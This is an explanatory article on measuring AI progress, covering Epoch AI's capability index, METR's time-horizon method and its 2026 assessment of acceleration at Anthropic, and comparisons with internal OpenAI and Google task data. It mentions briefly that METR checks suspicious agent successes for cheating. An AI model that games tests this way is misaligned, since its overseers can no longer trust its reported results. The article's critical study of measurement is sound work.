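A profile is less reliable for comparing a model's different abilities than for tracking changes in a single ability. To say that a model is better at logic than at understanding other minds, we need to know that level 4 is equally demanding on both scales. Zhou and colleagues intend the scales to be comparable, but agreement between raters on each scale does not establish this. Comparing the logical ability of an old and a new model avoids the problem because it uses only one scale.

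The published profiles are also out of date. The newest of the 15 models are from early 2025, and the best of them, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the items correctly. The battery has few items at level 5 or above, so it would probably be too easy to distinguish the leading models of late 2026. Zhou and colleagues propose keeping the existing scales and using a second rubric to rate the hardest items from 5 to "10+". Older models would mostly fail the new items, so their estimated abilities should change little, and researchers could continue the same series.

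## Combining benchmarks into one capability index

ADeLe needs a model's answer to every test item, but most models have only a handful of published overall benchmark scores. These scores are hard to compare across several years. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0%, although GPT-2 was much better. Few models have scores on both old and new benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

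Their solution is to put models and benchmarks on a single scale. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b · (C_m − D_b)))

Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the same formula. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two of its researchers co-wrote it, but the index belongs to Epoch AI alone.

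The formula comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together, so that examiners can compare students who sat different exams. Here a whole benchmark takes the place of a question. Ho and colleagues started from a simpler idea, that a score rises in a straight line with capability until it reaches 100%. In practice the approach to 0% and 100% is gradual, so they used an S-shaped curve. With a slope of 1 it is the same as ADeLe's simple formula and gives these scores:

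| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 98% |

A model that moves from 0 to 1 on the index gains 23 points in the middle of the test's score range, while one that moves from 3 to 4 gains only three points near the top. The two steps are equal on the index because each multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

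The slope determines how quickly a benchmark goes from too hard to too easy. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models of similar capability better, but it also saturates sooner.

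### How shared models connect the tests

Suppose three models have taken two tests, each with a slope of 1:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not taken |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | Not taken | 73% |

Model A's capability equals the old test's difficulty, which we can set at 0. Model B's 88% on the old test puts its capability two units higher, at 2. B scored 27% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is one unit above B's capability, at 3. Model C's capability is one unit above that, at 4. Although A and C have no test in common, we can now predict that C would score 98% on the old test and A about 5% on the new one.

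The connection between the two tests depends entirely on model B, and it would be much weaker if B had nearly saturated the old test. A score of 98% would put B 3.9 units above the old test's difficulty, and a score of 99% would put it 4.6 units above. That one-point difference, which a few wrong answer keys could cause, would shift the estimates for the new test's difficulty and model C's capability by 0.7 units. This is why Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. In real data the slopes are also unknown, so a new test needs at least two shared models of different capability to determine both its slope and its difficulty.

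Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty that discourages extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The program receives no information about release dates or computing power, so the rise in estimated capability over time comes from fitting the scores.

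Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are probably too high.

### The scale and its uncertainty

Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores, and neither would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. The scale's zero point and unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, while Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It is meaningful to say that a third model is halfway between these two, but not that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

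The paper and the current index calculate uncertainty differently. Ho and colleagues moved one model's capability away from its best estimate until the fit became 5% worse, and used that distance as the error bar. The error bar shows how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but it doesn't give the probability that the true value lies within it.

Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which produces many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given the scores. A model's ECI is the average over these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and assumes less noise when the expected score is near 0% or 100%. If scores on a benchmark typically vary by 10 points around an expected score of 50%, they vary by about 4 points around 95%. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no intervals because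 their values are fixed, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. The intervals don't account for the possibility that a different list of benchmarks would rank the models differently.

### Values and growth rates

The paper's estimates run up to late 2025. On its own scale, some of them are:

| Model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |
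| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 |
| o1, high reasoning effort | 2.28 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 2.51 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 2.65 |

From 2023 onwards, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is very roughly 13 points a year on Epoch AI's ECI scale, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the table and 20 points apart on that scale. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse data from before 2023, the rate fell to 0.42 units a year.

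The pace changed over time, which a single rate does not show. The researchers fitted two straight lines, using a program to find where they met. The lines met at April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, or 1.95 times as fast. With the older data included, the ratio was about 1.7.

This is suggestive, but the method often finds accelerations that aren't there. When Ho and colleagues tested it on artificial data, it usually detected a real doubling within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when there was none. If a doubling and no acceleration were equally likely beforehand, and the method caught every doubling, a positive result would be right only about 72% of the time. The acceleration in the real data also fell just short of the researchers' threshold of 2.

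Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides better evidence. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted the later part. For the ECI, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. A mathematics index and METR's time horizons (the length of task that models can complete) showed the same pattern.

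The mathematics index and the ECI share several benchmarks, so these results are not fully independent. A fourth series, based on the programming test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for much. However, its data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be limited to areas such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error.

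### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used an index of this kind in November 2026 to estimate whether progress had sped up again at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is unusual because METR saw data on models that Anthropic had not released. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not get unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to internal systems.

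The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

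The second row is as important as the first because its figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The choice of analysis therefore matters more than the interval around the main estimate suggests. METR says the figure may be lower with all developers because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Readers can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might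 not have settled the matter.

There are other reasons for caution. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The estimate concerns tasks with clear specifications, a qualification that summaries can easily omit. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

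The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She also estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate, because they are only one source of progress. If experiments matter as much as researchers' labour, that would take four to nine times the labour, and more as the easy ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about 12 times, which is broadly consistent with this, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

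### Objections to the fitted lines

The acceleration may be real but have a more ordinary cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024 and continued after METR's assessment, nostalgebraist (2024) looks at each company's best models separately. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and this produced the acceleration in the overall ECI. Anthropic's rate did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale training of reasoning models later than OpenAI did.

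This would explain why METR's estimate is lower when it includes other developers. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI helped start the acceleration. The disagreement is about why the faster pace has continued, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

Another objection is that a sudden jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose an index rises steadily by 15 points a year but also jumps 8 points in the middle of one year. A straight line fitted to five evenly spaced readings from that year would have a slope of about 25 points a year, or 1.6 times the usual pace.

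Anthropic's scores may include such a jump, because in 2026 the company introduced Mythos, a family of larger models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at that point and found that the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the faster line ten weeks later gave a ratio of 1.69. So a jump alone doesn't explain the data, but including one lowers the estimate. dprkay guesses that progress is now about twice as fast, but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026. dprkay also says the whole pattern could be noise, since the error bars are large.

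Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the results from public models alone could be explained by one jump with no change in pace, but argues that unreleased internal models rule this out. Adding recent internal models raised Anthropic's earlier estimate of about 1.7 to METR's 1.9. His reply is reasonable, but the strongest evidence against the single-jump explanation then comes from a few models that outsiders cannot test.

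### Whether one number is enough

The index is based on the assumption that a single number can summarise a model, which Ho and colleagues say is false but chose for simplicity. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI found two components in nearly the same data. The second, nicknamed "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

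They defend the simple formula on the grounds that it works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Epoch AI has since added separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, so a model could have a mathematics score of 160 but a general ECI of 155. Formulas with several factors may describe the differences between models better, but they need more data, and even the general index has too few models that have taken many tests.

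An index that fits existing scores well might still rise at a different rate if it were built from different tests. For example, if many of its tests measure coding and developers put more effort into coding, the index can accelerate while other skills improve at the same pace as before.

### Whether the benchmarks are representative

Epoch AI's index uses 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. Epoch AI looks for tests that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, but Ho and colleagues admit that their own set probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. The weighting is also partly accidental, because a benchmark split into two similar halves would count roughly twice, even with the same questions and answers.

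To see how much the choice of benchmarks mattered, Ho and colleagues randomly removed some of them and repeated the calculation 100 times. The growth rate mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks. But if most of the benchmarks share a bias, such as using only short, clear questions, random removal can't correct it, because most of the remaining benchmarks will share it too.

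Comparisons with practical work suggest that this is a serious limitation. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from ECI scores with those measured on real work inside two AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Some of the gap may come from converting ECI scores to task lengths and not from the index itself. Epoch AI does not claim that other things people care about rise in proportion to the ECI. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions a plan to let users choose their own set of benchmarks.

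### Whether equal steps are equal progress

Epoch AI calls the ECI scale linear, and says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The formula guarantees only that, on any one benchmark, equal steps multiply the odds of success by the same factor. Ten ECI points multiply the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2 on WeirdML.

If we stretched the upper part of the scale and changed the shape of the curve to match, the predicted scores would be exactly the same. It is hard to choose between shapes from the data, because when Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it fitted about as well. The choice affects claims about acceleration, which depend on how far apart the scale places successive models.

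People's impressions don't always match the spacing between scores either. The estimated gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 1 unit, compared with 0.6 between GPT-3 and GPT-4, yet many users found the later improvement less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, and that the estimate for GPT-3 is unreliable. The best support for the scale is that its scores rise almost in step with the logarithm of time horizons. Researchers measure time horizons in a completely different way, and they also grew faster from 2024.

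### Whether training for the tests bends the line

Developers can train their models to score highly on well-known benchmarks, which raises the index more than it raises general capability. Epoch AI acknowledges that this happens, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do it more than others. Using results from independent leaderboards and Epoch AI's own tests helps against selective reporting but not against this kind of training.

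Ho and colleagues tried to measure the effect by comparing nine recent benchmarks that large developers had used in their announcements with ten that they had not. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few benchmarks the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Using a benchmark in an announcement is also only a rough sign that a developer trained for it.

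More importantly, the test measures the size of the gap, not whether it is growing. As with selective reporting, a constant advantage would leave the slope correct, so training for benchmarks distorts the trend only if developers do more of it over time or get better at it. dprkay suggests that the index may tend to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what current models can and cannot do. This could partly hide a real acceleration, which would push the estimate in the opposite direction from increased training for benchmarks.

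## Measuring difficulty by human working time

Time horizons are easier for newcomers to understand than scores on a capability index, because they measure a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that human working time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR thinks this makes sense because models often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

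### From timed people to a trend line

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which works like this:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. For times of one hour and four hours, this is two hours.
2. A model attempts each task six times without help, using software that lets it write and run programs. A scoring program marks each attempt, and people check suspicious successes for cheating.
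3. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%.
5. METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale the points lie near a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

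The easiest tasks include looking up a fact. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* gives a harder example, speeding up a Python program by using a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, α depends on the model's ability, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the length doubles. If h is the 50% horizon, this is the same as

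p = 1 / (1 + exp(β · log₂(t / h)))

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope β of 0.6. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the exponent is 1.2 and the chance of success is about 23%. An 80% chance requires log-odds of 1.39, which means halving the two-hour length 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 times, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

Other curves are possible. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, a 2026 study of horizons on mathematical programming puzzles, compares the logistic curve with exponential decay, in which every extra minute of human work carries the same risk of failure. Both curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar size. But for the invented model above, they differ a great deal on long tasks:

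| Task length | Success, logistic curve | Success, exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |

The 80% horizon also depends on the whole curve, because METR does not fit the top and bottom separately. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that if a model gets better at long tasks that it usually fails, the fitted curve can become flatter, which can lower the model's 80% horizon.

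### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work before it breaks down. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also cannot get a long horizon by doing many short tasks. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one at the same time.

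The 50% is also an average across tasks, and a model usually either succeeds on every attempt at a task or fails on every attempt. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. The standard curve would have predicted about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

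A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a person's daily work. The professionals METR hired had never seen the projects, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new employee than for someone who knows the code. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, but most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

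### Three versions of the trend

METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A doubling time of d months is equivalent to growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) per year, so seven months gives about 3.3-fold growth a year, the figure in *METR Time Horizons*.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes much longer tasks.

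| Version | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Original tasks, models to late 2025 | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Original tasks, models to late 2025 | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
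| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | – | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The faster growth in the January version comes partly from the new tasks. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although none of these models had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The 95% intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap, at 129 to 211 days for the old tasks and 107 to 161 days for the new ones.

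The November figure has a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months, or growth of 5.5-fold to 52-fold a year. The central estimate, about 110 days, lies between the two recent rates from January. This suggests that the fast pace continued through 2026, but it is not evidence of a further acceleration.

The horizons became hard to measure in early 2026 because the tasks were too short for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. With the longer tasks, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about one human work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

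The trend is much faster when models are compared with people instead of held to a fixed 50% success rate. People, like models, fail more often on longer tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest tasks on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The result depends heavily on why the people failed, because someone who gave up after a few hours might have succeeded with more time or a stronger incentive.

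### Extending the line

Many people use these trends to predict when AI will be able to do very long projects. If the current horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month (about 170 hours) in roughly seven months and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in 20 months, or around the middle of 2028. At the ends of METR's interval, the working year would be 12 or 28 months away. With the old seven-month doubling time, it would be about 40 months away.

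The conclusion that AI will soon do tasks that take a person a year depends on several assumptions. The human completion times must be roughly right. Each doubling in task length must add about the same difficulty, even for tasks longer than any METR has tested. The trend must also continue, and success on the test tasks must carry over to ordinary work.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although many of the lengths are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks had no usable human times, so METR relied on experts' estimates. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, and in Time Horizon 1.1 only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that METR's data listed as taking 18 hours in its easy version and 10 hours in its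 hard version.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in November with this uncertainty included:

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Intervals around horizons widen by 14% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the differences between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
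| Any of the variations tested | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

The doubling time is more stable because an error that affects all models alike does not change the slope.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious. ErnestScribbler mentions that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, and the public data can't rule this out. Suppose this made the longest tasks look half as long as they would be for an average professional. The newest models' horizons would then be too short by up to half, while older models' would be about right, so METR would have underestimated how fast horizons have grown.

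Random errors have a different effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for them could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although anything from no change to a 60% reduction is possible. This is probably because some of the tasks labelled as longest are really shorter, so success on them makes a model look better than it is. The same correction might raise 80% horizons by about 20%. The two analyses partly offset each other for the 50% horizon, so whether METR's values are too high or too low overall is unclear. They are probably right to within a factor of two or three for tasks like METR's.

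### Whether every doubling is equally hard

METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time a task's length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption using the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty mainly from which models could do it, and allowed any relation between difficulty and human time that did not slope downwards.

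Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

For example, suppose a model improves enough to raise its success rate on tasks at its old horizon from 50% to 60%, which adds 0.41 to the log-odds. If the slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.6. If the slope is only 0.1, it grows by a factor of 17.

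Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's approach did, on all twelve measures they used. The improvement came largely from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the estimates for the strongest models barely changed. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). So METR's chart seems to show relative ability on these tasks well, even if some of the times on its axis are wrong.

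The available data support this relation between working time and difficulty only for tasks of up to about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the same relation for longer tasks. If difficulty hardly rises between a week and a month of work, time horizons could rise sharply with little real improvement in the models. If difficulty rises steeply, because long projects need some ability that short ones don't, growth in time horizons could stall even as models keep improving at the usual rate.

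The doubt about equal steps on the capability index applies here too. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so it makes no sense to call the growth of capability itself exponential. The objection is sound, but it matters less for some uses of the chart. For example, the claim that a model can complete half of the week-long tasks of a certain kind doesn't depend on whether a week-long task is twice as hard as a half-week one.

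### Whether the trend will continue

METR compared several trend shapes on its original data and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. It also sees no sign of growth slowing. But a good fit to past data is weak evidence about the future. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found four reasonable models that fit the Time Horizon 1.1 data equally well but give very different forecasts.

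Recent data points also depend on few tasks. In 2025, the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in that range. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could have trained for them, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on the six-year trend and on similar trends in other data. This is a fair defence of the long-run trend but a weaker defence of the faster trend since 2024.

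So far, simple extrapolation has underestimated growth in time horizons. Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but the horizon now reported is a work week, about twice as long. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. The November update shows no such slowdown yet, but the predicted period has another year left.

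### Judgement and other domains

A program can check the answers to METR's usual tasks, so AI's fast progress on them may not extend to other work. The November update therefore includes some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on these tasks.

In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago, so the bar is probably lower than real usefulness. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

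The results suggest that models are improving at such work but still do it less well than people. There are too few results to estimate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results, but said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

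Horizons also vary among domains where answers are easy to check. METR found similar exponential growth outside software, but the horizons themselves differed in length. It expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a 40-hour horizon in software would have a 24-minute horizon in a domain where horizons are 100 times shorter.

Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic, and he does not think that the other domains confirm the trend. In a reply about the article, he points out that annotators guessed many of the human times in those domains too, and that developers train heavily for all of these tests. Agreement between the trends is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

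The method hardly works in some domains. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time was only weakly related to success on questions about videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result for a broad range of work tasks. When the relationship is this weak, the curve is almost flat, and a small improvement can change the horizon enormously, as in the example with a slope of 0.1. Human time is a good measure of difficulty for METR's software tasks, but other kinds of work may need a different measure.

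### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Data from companies that use AI agents in their own research test more directly whether benchmark results carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how an AI program classified the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents. The program estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

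OpenAI's success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone intervened at least once to help the agent. METR's agents work alone, so these rates are not directly comparable with METR's.

OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working on their own completed 46% of the research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). A single time horizon for "AI research" would hide these differences, though differences in task length may explain some of the gap.

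Naam compares benchmark-based horizons with practical work, using the November report and similar data from Google. His figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's agents and 9 minutes for Google's. The benchmark-based 80% horizon for the leading models at the start of September is an estimated 26.7 hours, which is 133 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 177 times as long as the Google one. When he compares the companies' data with benchmark-based estimates for the same models, the ratios are much smaller but still above 30.

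These gaps are large, but the longer horizons are conversions from ECI scores, not METR measurements. The units may also differ, because METR's times are for people new to a project, and an experienced researcher might do the same task much faster.

The 80% level probably makes the gap look larger than it is. Errors in the estimated human times mix short tasks with long ones, which flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. OpenAI's curve seems flatter than the one in the earlier example. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes and a 46% success rate at around three hours imply a slope of about 0.4 per doubling and a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. That is still about a twentieth of the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI's figures may cover different months and models.

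Impossible requests, an objection that Naam discusses, have a similar effect. Suppose that 15% of researchers' requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. An agent would then have to succeed at 94% of the remaining requests to succeed at 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, this would make the 80% horizon about five times shorter. METR removes or repairs faulty tasks when it finds them, so its results are less affected. Such requests matter to a company deciding how much work it can hand over to an agent, but failing at them is not evidence that the agent lacks skill.

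Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's September report contains an important caveat here. Researchers have been changing which tasks they delegate, and higher-level and longer tasks are becoming more common. This could hide an improvement, as in the following invented figures for tasks that would all take a person about two hours:

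| | Routine tasks completed | Difficult tasks completed | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 90 of 100 | 6 of 20 | 80% |
| Autumn | 95 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 70% |

The agents got better at both kinds of task, but their overall success rate fell because researchers gave them a larger share of the difficult kind. METR's trend avoids this problem because all models tested on the same version of its test get much the same tasks.

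Selection can also make agents look better than they are. Researchers have little reason to delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the records omit many tasks agents can't do. In August 2026, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output at OpenAI.

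## What experts expect and how their forecasts fared

Benchmarks and time horizons depend on tasks that someone can set and score today. Researchers can also ask experts when a machine will fold laundry as fast as a shop employee or write a bestselling novel, and later check the predicted dates against events.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early survey of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The best-known series of surveys since then comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley.

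### The AI Impacts surveys

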